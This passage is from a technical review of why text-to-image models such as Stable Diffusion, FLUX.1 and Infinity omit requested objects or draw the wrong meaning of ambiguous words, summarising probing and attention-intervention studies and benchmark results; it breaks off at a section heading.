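White and Cotterell (2022), in *Schrödinger's Bat*, suggest that the text encoder's vector for "bat" is roughly a sum of its meanings. A translation program eventually has to choose one word, which settles the matter, but nothing in denoising forces a choice. To test whether an image model can draw from such a mixture, they gave Stable Diffusion the average of two encoded prompts, for example

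$$0.5\,\mathrm{CLIP}(\text{dog}) + 0.5\,\mathrm{CLIP}(\text{lake})$$

Both things appeared in 41.5 percent of the images and only one in 55.2 percent. These figures are for pairs that had already been seen to work, so the rate for arbitrary pairs is probably lower. The average of "cat" and "dog" gave a hybrid animal. Editing the vector for "bat" itself gave more direct support. Removing the part that pointed toward one meaning and strengthening the other could steer which bat appeared.

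Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*, found much lower rates of doubling. They gave 11 open diffusion models 171 ambiguous words, one word per prompt, and generated 50 images for each. Human raters saw two or more meanings in 2.9 percent of images from CogView 4, the lowest rate, and 7.0 percent from Playground v2.5, the highest.

The drop from 80 percent doesn't show that newer models have solved the problem, because the studies used different prompts. Rassin and colleagues wrote theirs to provoke it, usually by adding context for the less common meaning. Without that context, only "bass" and "date" produced both meanings in DALL·E 2. Kaskov and colleagues used words without context and tested no closed or autoregressive models. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 prompts on current systems.

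Their results also link double meanings to indirect anchoring. The word "stitch" produced the Disney character Stitch in 63.6 percent of images and a sewing stitch in 18.0 percent. "Bat" produced the animal in 87.3 percent, Batman in 38.5 percent, and a baseball bat in none. The first two shares add up to 125.8 percent, so at least a quarter of the images must have contained both the animal and Batman.

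### Is the figure really unrelated?

Mario's appearance surprises only someone who doesn't know the game. In other cases, even a well-informed user can't see the connection, because the word that caused the image isn't in what they typed. Kaskov and colleagues give the example of a Russian word for a romantic meeting, which a translation program turns into "date", so the image model may draw the fruit.

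One study tested 37 Russian words that translate into 17 English ones, so the image model receives the same English word whichever meaning the user had in mind. If every picture shows exactly one of the listed meanings, it will be the wrong one in 20 of 37 cases on average, or 54 percent. The measured error rate was 50 percent. It fell to 22 percent when a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, while the meaning was still clear. Prompt rewriting can similarly hide the connection between the user's words and the image if it adds a red cap and overalls that the user never sees in the prompt.

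Sometimes the word that shapes the image never appears in the prompt. Rassin and colleagues asked DALL·E 2 for "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird and a construction site". The pictures showed both a bird resembling a crane and a construction crane. When they shortened the prompt to "a bird and a construction site", the effect disappeared. The description apparently led the model to the concept of a crane, and from there to the machine with the same name.

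A practical way to check where the figure comes from is to generate a few dozen images with different seeds, count how many contain it, then replace one word of the prompt at a time and count again. If the figure disappears along with a particular word, that word is connected to it, even if the connection looks odd. If it appears in only one image out of 50, the starting noise is the likelier explanation. If it keeps appearing whatever the prompt says, the model tends to draw it in general, and only in this case is the figure unrelated to the request.

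After the replacement, though, the prompt still has to describe a scene where the figure could plausibly appear. Rassin and colleagues found a crosswalk in 10 of 12 images of "a zebra and a street" and in none of "a zebra and a gravel street", and concluded that the zebra's stripes had spread to the street. But gravel streets rarely have crosswalks anyway. Replacing "zebra" with "horse" would have tested the idea directly.

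## Missing objects in FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5: is the word lost in the text or in the image?

FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use joint attention and a larger text encoder than Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they still leave out objects. If a prompt asks for a cat and a frog and the model draws only the cat, the text encoder may have failed to represent "frog", or the image model may have failed to draw the frog despite a good representation. A better encoder would fix only the first problem.

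The encoder processes the prompt once, before denoising, and doesn't use the starting noise, so its output is the same for every seed. If a frog appears with one seed but not with another, the difference can't come from the encoder. The encoder can still make frogs rarer across all seeds, so a study of it has to compare many images.

### The second word contains some of the first

Chen, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *A Cat Is A Cat (Not A Dog!)*, made such a comparison with Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP's text encoder. They wrote 400 prompts that each named two of 17 animals, then reversed the order of the animals and generated the images again with the same seeds. An object detector sorted the results:

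| The image contains | Original order | Reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| Both animals | 12.25% | 11.75% |
| Only the animal named first | 46.00% | 47.00% |
| Only the animal named second | 20.00% | 21.75% |
| A mixture of the two | 20.25% | 18.75% |
| Neither | 1.50% | 0.75% |

The detector agreed with people on only 81 percent of the images, so the exact shares are uncertain. But the advantage moved to the other animal when the order changed, so a detector that recognizes some animals better than others can't explain it.

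In CLIP's text encoder, a mask prevents each token from attending to later tokens. In "a cat and a dog", the vector for "dog" therefore contains some information about the cat, but the vector for "cat" contains none about the dog. Tunanyan and colleagues traced the effect of word order to the encoder, and the mask is a plausible cause.

Chen and colleagues then replaced the vector for the second animal with one from a prompt that named only that animal, such as "a photo of a dog". The share of images with only the second animal rose from 20 to 30.25 percent, making the balance between the two animals more even, but the share with both fell from 12.25 to 7 percent. A gentler method, which adjusts the vectors until they are less alike, avoided this loss. It reduced the first animal's advantage from 2.65:1 to 1.39:1, but the share with both animals rose only from 14.5 to 15 percent. Mixing between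 the word vectors evidently influences which animal appears, but it explains little of why only one does.

*Magnet* (Zhuang, Hu and Gao, 2024) found a similar result with colored objects. Its method shifts each object's word vector toward its own color and away from the other colors in the prompt. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, this raised human raters' score for correct colors from 59.1 to 74.0, but their score for objects present rose only from 65.8 to 68.6. Attend-and-Excite, which changes the image latent rather than the text, raised the score for objects present to 84.6. At least in this older model, changing the text mostly improved colors and did less for missing objects than changing the image.

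### Drawing a picture from a single token

FLUX.1 relies mainly on T5, a language model trained on text alone, whose encoder lets every token take information from both earlier and later ones. Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the Flow*, examined what its vectors contain by having the image model draw from a few of them at a time. They encode the full prompt, keep the vectors $h_i$ of a chosen set of tokens $S$, and replace the rest with vectors $p_i$ from a prompt made up entirely of padding:

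$$\tilde{t}_i = \begin{cases} h_i & \text{if } i \in S \\ p_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The tokenizer splits "pelican" into "pe", "lic" and "an", but only the vector for "lic" produces a pelican on its own. Kaplan and colleagues call such a token representative. They tested 3,891 nouns and adjectives from 1,053 prompts on FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, and used a VLM to judge the images. Of these items, 89 percent had at least one representative token. Of the items with none, 88 percent were also missing from the image made with all of their tokens, and they were usually missing from the full prompt's image too.

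That link doesn't show which part of the system failed, because FLUX.1 also draws the test pictures. A token may produce no tuba because its vector is poor or because the image model hasn't learned to draw one.

To separate these possibilities, Kaplan and colleagues bypassed the image model by using *Patchscopes* (2024), a framework in which the experimenter inserts a language model's internal vector into a new prompt and reads the text the model produces from it. FLUX.1 uses only the encoder half of T5, but the complete T5 also has a decoder that writes text. They put the vectors of each neglected item into the template "describe <item>" and had the decoder write a description, which GPT-4o then judged.

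The description was accurate in 67 percent of the neglected cases. For example, the tuba's description was "a musical instrument played by blowing into the mouthpiece", although the image model hadn't drawn a tuba. In the other 33 percent, the description was wrong or incomplete, which suggests that the problem was in the encoder.

The 67 percent may overstate the encoder's performance. The description of the tuba fits a trumpet equally well, so a vector can pass this test without containing enough detail for a picture. The neglected items also differ from the missing frog, because none of their tokens produced the item even with every other word removed, whereas image models can easily draw a frog by itself. The figure is therefore better evidence about things that FLUX.1 can't draw than about things that it drops when something else is in the prompt.

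The single-token test works less well with CLIP. In SDXL-Turbo, which uses CLIP's encoder, 55 percent of items had no representative token, compared with 11 percent in FLUX.1-schnell. But CLIP gathers much of the prompt's meaning in the marker that ends the text, so a weak vector for "frog" doesn't mean that the encoder has lost that information. Images drawn from the end marker alone matched the prompt 62 percent of the time, against 73 percent for the full prompt. When Chen and colleagues hid all the words of a prompt from the image model, leaving only the end marker and the padding, 96 percent of images still showed at least one of the animals or a mixture of them.

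Kaplan and colleagues also studied a failure that clearly starts in the encoder. In "bats fly around a baseball stadium", the stadium changes the vector for "bats", and FLUX.1 draws baseball bats. They collected 110 prompts of this kind, partly from Rassin and colleagues, and replaced the affected vector with one encoded without the misleading context. The share of wrong meanings fell from 94 to 14 percent on FLUX.1-schnell and from 79 to 20 percent on FLUX.1-dev. (They couldn't replace vectors in the closed model Nano Banana, but estimated the rate there at 26 percent by changing the context, for instance to a football stadium.)

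Replacing the encoder's output can remove most of the failures when the encoder is at fault. But when Chen and colleagues made nearly the same replacement for missing animals, fewer images contained both animals. The two studies used different encoders, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Someone could repeat the replacement on FLUX.1 with prompts that lose an object.

### Between the encoder and the picture

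Information about a word can also be lost after the word leaves the encoder. In joint attention, every layer of the image model rewrites the text vectors, but the training loss measures only errors in the image. *Prompt Reinjection* (2026) calls this loss of information "prompt forgetting". Its evidence comes from small classifiers that each use the text vectors from one layer to sort tokens into nouns, adjectives, spatial relations, numerals and everything else. Their accuracy fell in deeper layers of Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, most steeply for spatial relations.

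Adding text vectors from an early layer back into later ones raised GenEval scores by 6.48 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 5.64 percent for FLUX.1. GenEval uses a detector to check whether images contain the requested objects. The gains suggest that some of the fading harms the images. However, the vector for "frog" may still mean frog even when a classifier can no longer recognize it as a noun.

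The fading may also be harmless if the necessary information has already passed from the word into the image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that this happens in Qwen-Image. The model's text encoder is a vision-language model that wraps each prompt in a chat template, which puts five formatting tokens after the user's words. On GenEval prompts, attention from the image patches to the average formatting token was 6.4 times as high as to the average word.

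Li and colleagues traced how information about an object's identity moves through the network by swapping vectors and blocking connections. It moves from the words to the image patches in the first block, and from the patches to the formatting tokens in the second. Deeper layers then get it from the formatting tokens. Turning off the quarter of attention heads that attended most to the words lowered the GenEval score by only 1.4 points. This test covered only the late denoising steps, when the layout has already settled, so it could miss heads that matter earlier. Even so, low attention to "frog" in the deeper layers is poor evidence that the frog has been neglected, since the word's meaning may already have reached the patches in the first block.

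Other work also suggests that the meaning is often present but unused. *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) increases the variance of the text vectors before joint attention, which makes rare concepts appear in the images without further training. In *ORCA*, Hemmat, Sanian and colleagues (2026) note that the failures persist even though developers added T5 because CLIP loses track of how words relate to each other. They conclude that the information is present but misaligned with the image. They trained small models with an extra loss that ties the forming image to features from a vision model. One with 458 million parameters did better on GenEval after 200,000 steps than the best comparison model did after 400,000. But they trained on low-resolution captioned photographs from MSCOCO, so it is unclear how far the result applies to models the size of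 FLUX.1.

### Detecting an absence in the word's vector

The image can alter the text vectors in joint attention, so Baek and colleagues asked whether the vector for "frog" changes when the frog is missing from the image. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect a property in a network's internal vectors. Each probe was trained to predict whether an object was present in the finished image from the key vector of the object's word in one attention head of FLUX.1-dev.

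The training data came from prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". Two vision models had to agree on whether each object was present. For every type of object, the researchers used equal numbers of present and missing examples, so a probe couldn't succeed by learning that some objects go missing more often. This left 822 examples, 168 of them for testing.

The best of the 1,368 heads gave 91.0 percent accuracy, and the best 300 all gave more than 80 percent. Picking the best of so many heads inflates the top score, but if all the probes were guessing, the best would get only about 63 percent of 168 examples right. Probes in the first layers performed close to chance, presumably because the text vectors did not yet contain much information from the image. The most accurate probes were in the middle layers.

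The probes' predictions track the image as it forms. In one run, the book became recognizable at the fourth step and the car at the fifth, and each object's predicted probability began to rise at the step when it became recognizable. Early in a run, the probes indicate that nearly every object is absent, including those that later appear. They therefore show that the vector for the word "frog" contains information, partway through the run, about whether there is a frog in the picture, not that a defect in the word prevents the frog from appearing from the start.

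Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses both CLIP and T5. Probes on the T5 vectors behaved much as they did in FLUX.1, while probes on the CLIP vectors stayed inaccurate throughout.

### Strengthening the signal of absence

Baek and colleagues turned this finding into a remedy, Omission Signal Intervention. For each head $h$ in layer $l$, they average the key vectors of missing objects ($y = 0$) and of present ones ($y = 1$) and take the difference:

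$$\delta^{(l,h)} = \mathbb{E}[k \mid y = 0] - \mathbb{E}[k \mid y = 1], \qquad \theta^{(l,h)} = \frac{\delta^{(l,h)}}{\lVert \delta^{(l,h)} \rVert}$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from "present" to "missing", scaled to length 1. During generation, the program shifts the key vector of each object's word, $k_c$, in that direction:

$$k_c \leftarrow k_c + \alpha\,\sigma^{(l,h)}\,\theta^{(l,h)}$$

The factor $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the keys along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. For FLUX.1-dev, Baek and colleagues use $\alpha = 5$, which shifts the key by five standard deviations. They apply this shift in the 300 best heads during the first 15 of 30 steps.

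It may seem odd that making an object look more absent helps to produce it. The attention formula shows how this could work. The score between a word and a patch with query $q$ is $q \cdot k_c / \sqrt{d}$, so the shift adds

$$\frac{\alpha\,\sigma\,(q \cdot \theta)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

to it. A patch whose query points in the direction $\theta$ will attend more to the word. In the earlier example with "bowl" and "cat", a shift that adds 1.5 to the score for "cat" would raise its weight from 0.12 to 0.38. The method presumably works because the network has learned to respond to the signal of absence by drawing the object, but Baek and colleagues didn't examine the queries to confirm this.

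They tested the method on prompts that listed two to six objects:

| Objects in prompt | FLUX.1-dev | With intervention | Random direction | Reversed direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

On Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score rose from 0.82 to 0.89 with two objects and from 0.24 to 0.35 with six.

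Baek and colleagues call the gains from a random direction marginal, but with six objects it accounts for 12 of the 22 points. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come simply from disturbing the keys. The reversed direction is more informative because it makes the results much worse, which wouldn't happen if any disturbance helped equally.

The researchers also applied the shift to one word at a time, regenerating 100 images in which FLUX.1-dev had left out an object. The missing object appeared in 70 percent of cases when they shifted its own word, compared with 14 percent when they shifted the words for objects already in the image.

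This result is the best available evidence on whether the encoder lost the word. The direction $\theta$ is the same for every object and is averaged over dozens of object types, so it contains almost no information about what any particular object looks like. The appearance of a recovered toaster must therefore come from the prompt's own vectors. This means that in at least 70 of the 100 failures, the encoder had supplied enough information for the image model to draw the object. However, the test used common objects, and the encoder may do worse with rarer objects such as a pawn or a tuba.

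### From two objects to six

If the score is the share of images that contain every requested object, it also shows whether the objects interfere with one another. If each of $n$ objects appeared independently with probability $p$, the score would be $p^n$, so $p$ is the $n$th root of the score:

| Objects in prompt | $p$, FLUX.1-dev | $p$, with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
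| 4 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.86 |

FLUX.1-dev draws all the objects in 18 percent of images with six objects. If the objects failed independently and $p$ stayed at 0.90, the figure would be 53 percent ($0.9^6 = 0.53$). Each object becomes less likely to appear as the list grows, much as in the older Stable Diffusion 2.1, although FLUX.1-dev starts from a far better rate.

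The detector may account for part of the decline. Six objects are smaller and overlap more, so a detector will miss some that a person would see. The intervention raises $p$ at every length but doesn't remove the decline. If $p$ had stayed at 0.96 with the intervention, about 78 percent of the six-object images would have been complete, but only 40 percent were.

The intervention also sometimes adds extra copies of an object, so a prompt for one cup may produce several. A detector that checks only whether a cup is present won't count this as an error.

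### Weak matching in the first steps

In *Delta-K*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of omission earlier in the run. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, words for objects that later went missing received less attention from the start. Attention statistics from the second step predicted omissions with an AUC of about 0.78, meaning they would correctly rank a randomly chosen pair of one missing and one present concept about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Early attention was a much weaker predictor in Stable Diffusion XL, where the AUC never exceeded 0.64.

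Wang and colleagues also describe the attention to missing concepts as spatially unstable, because its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation across patches divided by the mean) is higher. But a high coefficient doesn't necessarily mean that attention is scattered. A map spread evenly over the picture has a coefficient of 0, while a map confined to a tenth of the patches has a coefficient of 3, even if those patches form one compact region. A lower mean also raises the coefficient when the standard deviation stays the same. The high values could therefore reflect scattered attention, attention concentrated in one small area, or just weak attention, so there is better evidence that the attention is weak than that it is unstable.

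They interpret the weakness as a poor match between the patches' queries and the word's key, so their remedy changes the key. A short trial run, with a quarter of the usual steps, produces a rough image, and a VLM lists what is missing from it. The program then encodes the prompt again with the missing words masked and takes the difference:

$$\Delta K = K(P) - K(P_{\text{mask}}), \qquad K' = K + \alpha_t\,\Delta K$$

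If a cat is missing from the image, $\Delta K$ is roughly what the word "cat" contributes to the keys, and adding it strengthens that contribution. At each step, the program sets the strength $\alpha_t$ so that the missing words receive as close as possible to the attention that successful words received in the trial run.

Repeating the missing words in the prompt helped much less than Delta-K. On complex prompts in Stable Diffusion XL, repetition raised the score from 0.323 to 0.330, while Delta-K raised it to 0.353. This suggests that the image model doesn't drop objects merely because the prompt mentions them too briefly.

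But Delta-K's gains are small too. With FLUX.1-dev on ConceptMix, the share of fully correct images rose from 7 to 9 percent at the fifth difficulty level and from 3 to 4 percent at the sixth, and stayed at 3 percent at the seventh. If poor matching between queries and keys is the main cause of omission, this way of correcting it leaves most of the problem in place.

### Does the signal cause the omission?

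Omission Signal Intervention and Delta-K both change the keys of the missing words, and both studies find that early changes matter most. Delta-K worked better when Wang and colleagues limited it to the first 10 steps than when they applied it throughout the run. Baek and colleagues raised the two-object score from 0.82 to 0.88 by using Omission Signal Intervention in only the first 5 of 30 steps, and extending it beyond 15 steps added nothing. When they skipped the earliest steps, the score reached only 0.83.

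The timing leaves it unclear whether the omission signal determines which objects disappear. In the earliest steps, when intervening helps most, the probes tend to predict absence both for objects that will appear and for those that won't. They still work fairly well, with an average accuracy of 77 percent on vectors from the early steps and 84 percent on those from the intermediate steps. The attention statistics in Delta-K also show a difference by the second step, though in another model. But an early difference may not cause the omission, because the starting noise could produce both.

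A probe alone can't establish causes. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings, and Kaplan and colleagues preferred interventions partly because a probe can pick up spurious correlations. Even a perfect probe shows only that a vector contains some information, which the network may not use. Here the information is probably a result of the omission, since the word's vector changes as the object forms.

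The interventions are stronger evidence, because they show that changing a word's key changes whether its object appears. They still don't show that something was wrong with the key in an ordinary failed run, just as the success of Attend-and-Excite didn't show that weak attention had made the frog disappear. Baek and colleagues applied the reversed direction to all the object words at once. A better test could apply it to "frog" alone, in runs that draw both a cat and a frog, and find the smallest shift that removes the frog. If keys in ordinary failed runs differ by that much before any object has formed, the key is a likely cause. Otherwise, the next things to examine are the starting noise and the patches' queries.

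## Infinity and other autoregressive models: does the failure occur without diffusion?

Autoregressive image models don't generate images by removing noise, so unlucky starting noise and drift during denoising can't explain their mistakes. If such a model also draws the cat and leaves out the frog, the failure doesn't depend on diffusion. *Infinity and Beyond* (Shahabadi, Sepasian and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Infinity, an autoregressive model from ByteDance. The 2-billion-parameter version drew a single requested object in 99.7 percent of images, but both of two requested objects in only 79.8 percent.

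### One patch at a time

The older autoregressive method, next-token prediction, builds the picture patch by patch. Janus-Pro-7B, an open model from DeepSeek, represents an image as a grid of 24 by 24 tokens, each chosen from 16,384 possible codes, according to *Cross-Modal Forgetting and Transfer in Unified Multimodal Post-Training* (2026). The model fills the grid row by row from the top. For a prompt $c$ and image tokens $x_1, \dots, x_{576}$, the probability of the whole picture is

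$$p(x_1, \dots, x_{576} \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{576} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

At each position, the transformer gives every code a probability and the program samples one. Token 25, the first in the second row, depends on the prompt and the 24 tokens in the row above. The program cannot change a token once it is sampled, whereas a diffusion model can revise every patch at every step.

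Autoregressive models can receive the prompt in two ways. *EditInfinity* (2025) explains that the first DALL·E put words and image tokens into one sequence, while LlamaGen uses a separate text encoder to guide the image model. Janus-Pro uses one sequence, with the prompt first. Each token can attend only to earlier ones, so the vector for "frog" can't change as the model generates the image. The omission signal that Baek and colleagues found in FLUX.1's word vectors therefore can't arise in those of Janus-Pro.

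### From a coarse grid to a fine one

Infinity uses next-scale prediction. It works through 13 grids, starting with a single patch and ending with 64 by 64, and predicts all the patches of a grid at once. Each grid adds a correction to the ones before it. *Infinity* (2024) writes the running total as

$$F_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{up}(R_i)$$

where $R_i$ is the correction from grid $i$ and "up" enlarges it to full size. In a simplified case with one number per patch, the first grid might give 0.6 everywhere. If the second adds 0.3 on the left and subtracts 0.2 on the right, the totals are 0.9 and 0.4. The model takes the total so far, resized to fit the next grid, as its input for predicting the next correction.

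Infinity encodes the prompt with Flan-T5, a version of T5. It condenses the encoder's output into a single start token, from which it predicts the first grid. Every transformer block also cross-attends to the individual words.

ByteDance's researchers found that mistakes on coarse grids spread to finer ones and grow, so they flipped random bits of the image code during training to teach the model to correct errors. This raised the ImageReward score from 0.52 to 0.76, but they didn't measure whether it brought back missing objects.

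### Where words could compete

Infinity's cross-attention uses the same softmax as Stable Diffusion's, so the earlier calculation for "bowl" and "cat" applies unchanged.

In a model that puts the prompt and image in one sequence, the softmax divides attention among the prompt tokens and the image tokens generated so far, so the prompt's share could shrink as the image grows. However, *Autoregressive Image Generation Needs Only a Few Lines of Cached Tokens* (2025) reports that prompt tokens continue to attract attention, on average up to 20 times as much per token as image tokens in the shallow layers. At that ratio, 10 prompt tokens would receive about 29 percent of the attention after 500 image tokens. Some of this attention may do little to convey the prompt's meaning, as with the start marker in Stable Diffusion.

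Other explanations for keyword dominance in autoregressive models are hypotheses. *Understand Before You Generate* (2025) found that image tokens in LlamaGen attend mainly to the prompt and to neighboring tokens. A model that has begun a castle in the top rows might therefore keep extending it until no room is left for a coaster. *Context-Aware Autoregressive Image Generation for Emerging Reasoning Properties* (2026) attributes weaker coherence on complex prompts to the row-by-row order, though it doesn't mention missing objects specifically.

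Infinity could have a different problem. It samples all the patches of a grid at once, so the sample for one patch can't depend on the sample for its neighbor. It might start a crow in both patches when it should have started a flower in one of them.

Word order might matter in Janus-Pro because each of its tokens attends only to earlier ones, as in CLIP's text encoder. Prompting it with pairs of animals in both orders would show whether it favors the animal named first, as Stable Diffusion 1.4 does.

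### Six models on the same prompts

Shahabadi and colleagues compared four diffusion models with two sizes of Infinity. The two-object scores come from GenEval, with four images per prompt. The complex prompts come from T2I-CompBench++ and combine several objects and attributes. Their scores are averages over four seeds, not percentages of correct images.

| Model | Method | Parameters | Text encoder | Two objects | Complex prompts |
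|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | Diffusion | 3.5 billion | CLIP | 0.664 | 0.319 |
| PixArt-α | Diffusion | 0.6 billion | T5 (XXL) | 0.505 | 0.324 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Diffusion | 12 billion | CLIP and T5 (XXL) | 0.785 | 0.363 |
| FLUX.1-schnell | Diffusion | 12 billion | CLIP and T5 (XXL) | 0.894 | 0.364 |
| Infinity-2B | Next-scale | 2 billion | T5 (XL) | 0.798 | 0.382 |
| Infinity-8B | Next-scale | 8 billion | T5 (XL) | 0.937 | 0.397 |

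Infinity-2B scores 0.997 on single objects, so it would score 0.994 on pairs if the two objects failed independently. It actually scores 0.798, so the objects interfere with each other, as they do in Stable Diffusion. The 20 percent of images that fail may not all be missing an object, because an image can also fail if the two objects have merged or the detector doesn't recognize one of them.

Infinity-8B has the best score in both columns, but whether a model is autoregressive or uses diffusion explains little of the variation. On two objects, Infinity-2B falls between the two FLUX.1 models, which differ by 11 points despite having the same size and encoders. Scores for older models are also close. In the Infinity paper's table, the autoregressive model LlamaGen scores 0.34 on two objects, and the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 1.5 scores 0.38.

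The comparison can't isolate the effect of diffusion because the models differ in almost everything else:

- **Training data.** *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) kept one diffusion design and changed only the data. Synthetic images gave much better GenEval scores than web images, and a mixture of the two (49.5) beat twice as many synthetic images alone (48.0). The developers of *SimpleAR* (2025), a small next-token model, likewise attribute most of its gap to Infinity to the amount of training data.
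- **Size.** Infinity-8B beats Infinity-2B by 14 points on two objects, which is more than the gap between Infinity-2B and either FLUX.1 model. On complex prompts, the larger model gains only 0.015.
- **Text encoder.** Infinity uses a smaller version of T5 than FLUX.1 does, so encoder size can't explain its lead. But FLUX.1 also uses CLIP, and the encoders differ in their training.

Scores also depend on test conditions. Stable Diffusion XL scores 0.66 on two objects here but 0.74 in the Infinity paper, where Infinity-2B scores 0.85 after prompt rewriting.

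Shahabadi and colleagues suggest that Infinity may do well because it builds each grid explicitly on the structure of the previous one. Testing this would require training a diffusion model and a next-scale model of the same size with the same images, captions and text encoder.

### A crow, a flower and a missing chair

An intervention on Infinity provides the most direct evidence of how an autoregressive model loses an object. In *VISTA*, Shahabadi, Sepasian and Soleymani Baghshah (2026) prompted Infinity for "a white crow and a black flower", and the model drew a second bird in place of the flower. The attention maps for "crow" and "flower" overlapped almost completely on the 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 grids. The same kind of overlap best tracked missing objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

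VISTA adapts Attend-and-Excite. Before the model samples a grid, VISTA computes a loss from the attention maps and adjusts the transformer's inputs, up to five times per grid. For this prompt, the loss pulls the map for "white" toward the one for "crow" and away from those for "black" and "flower". VISTA restores the model's memory of earlier grids before each attempt because trial runs would otherwise corrupt it. It intervenes only on the 4 by 4, 6 by 6 and 8 by 8 grids, but the two maps stayed apart on all the finer ones. In another example, Infinity omitted a chair without VISTA, but drew both the chair and the box in front of it with VISTA.

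These are single examples. The design allows for a loss that would require every object to appear, but the researchers didn't use it or count recovered objects. Infinity-2B's GenEval score for relative position rose from 0.250 to 0.745, but most of that gain probably came from moving objects to the correct side. If the model draws both objects about 80 percent of the time, as it does on ordinary two-object prompts, missing objects can account for only about 20 of the 75 points it originally lost.

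Generating eight images per prompt and keeping the one with the highest ImageReward score didn't help much. The average over six categories was 0.471, compared with 0.480 for a single image. Either the errors recur across samples, as they do in keyword dominance, or ImageReward often picks the wrong image.

Adjusting a fourth grid also brought almost no further improvement, which suggests that Infinity determines the layout on its coarse grids, much as a diffusion model does in its early steps. But as with Attend-and-Excite, the remedy's success doesn't prove that it corrected the original cause.

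### Copying part of one picture into another

*LOCUS* (Huang, 2026) studied when next-token models determine different features of a picture. It ran Janus-Pro-7B on pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "a red car" and "a blue car". It then copied the network's internal vectors for the first part of one run into the other and checked whether the second picture changed to match.

The number of objects changed in half of the pairs after he had copied 48 of the 576 tokens. It took 84 tokens to change position in half of the pairs, 186 to change color and 216 to change whether an object was present. These figures come from only 3 to 11 pairs per feature, and the 95 percent interval for presence runs from 130 to 456 tokens.

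A larger test on LlamaGen-XL used 64 pairs of prompts in which only one prompt named a second object. Copying the first 16 of 256 tokens from the two-object run into the one-object run added the second object in 3 percent of cases, and it took 192 tokens to add it in half of them. The opening rows of a two-object picture are therefore not enough to make LlamaGen-XL draw both objects. But the model draws row by row, which may explain the delay, since an object low in the picture can't appear before the copied part reaches it. The test also doesn't show when a model loses an object that the user requested, because the prompt for the one-object run never included the second object.

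Huang also found that a classifier could predict an object's color from Janus-Pro's internal vectors with 67.1 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. But pushing the first few vectors toward a different color overrode the prompt in only 26.7 percent of trials, no better than pushing them in a random direction. Pushing the whole sequence toward the different color worked almost every time.

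Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured attention in Janus-1.3B in *Understanding Unified VLMs*. They ran each of 500 GenEval prompts once normally and once with the words replaced by padding, and compared the output of all 384 attention heads between the two runs. Some heads responded strongly to the change and others barely at all, and their ranking was nearly the same for every prompt (average correlation 0.97). In sample images, the responsive heads attended from an object's region to its word.

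Stable Diffusion 1.4 also depends on some attention heads much more than others. Park and colleagues showed this by disrupting heads until a concept vanished, whereas Luo and colleagues damped the least responsive heads and measured image quality, which improved slightly (FID fell from 10.51 to 9.92). Disrupting the heads that respond to one word and checking whether its object disappears would test neglect more directly.

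### What about the leading closed systems?

A product's name doesn't reliably show how the system generates images. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) describes the first DALL·E as generating image tokens autoregressively in a single stream with the text, while the Infinity paper lists DALL·E 2 and 3 as diffusion models. OpenAI later described GPT-4o's image generator as autoregressive. That description doesn't necessarily apply to GPT Image 1.5 or GPT Image 2, and it isn't evidence about Google's Nano Banana.

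Prompt rewriting makes these systems harder to study. Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, report that GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana rewrite prompts without showing the rewritten version. If an object is missing from the image, an outsider can't tell whether the rewriter dropped the word or the image model ignored it.

The same study tested the reverse problem, where a system draws something the prompt mentions but doesn't ask to see. Given "The coach is as fierce as a tiger", Google's system put a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. All eight systems in the study made such errors, in 41 to 73 percent of images, though most of the prompts were chosen because they had already caused one. Evidently, a word can make closed systems too draw what it usually depicts, whatever method they use.

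### Diffusion or shared causes?

The two-object scores rule out diffusion as a necessary cause. They don't show that Infinity and Stable Diffusion lose objects for the same reason.

Still, Infinity shares several of the suspected causes with diffusion models. It weighs prompt words against each other in the same kind of softmax, and its training data includes LAION, the source of the castle photographs and of the captions that link "plumber" to Mario. Its encoder also belongs to the T5 family, and Kaplan and colleagues traced some of FLUX.1's omissions to T5. These shared causes therefore currently explain the failure better than diffusion does, though diffusion may make it worse in some models.

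The causal evidence on autoregressive models is limited, consisting mainly of Huang's small patching experiments, which didn't involve neglected objects, and a few example images from Infinity. Running DominanceBench on Infinity would show whether the castle still suppresses the coaster in a model that learned from similar photographs without denoising. Lowering Infinity's attention to "frog" on the coarse grids, in runs that would otherwise draw both animals, would show whether weak attention is enough to remove the frog from the image.

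## From GenEval to GenOlympiad: what scores show about current models

Infinity-8B's lead over FLUX.1 is based partly on GenEval scores. If GenEval's checking program fails to detect a frog that the model drew, the score falls as if the frog were missing. Such mistakes now seem to make up a large share of the failures that GenEval reports for strong models.

### Looking for a baseball bat

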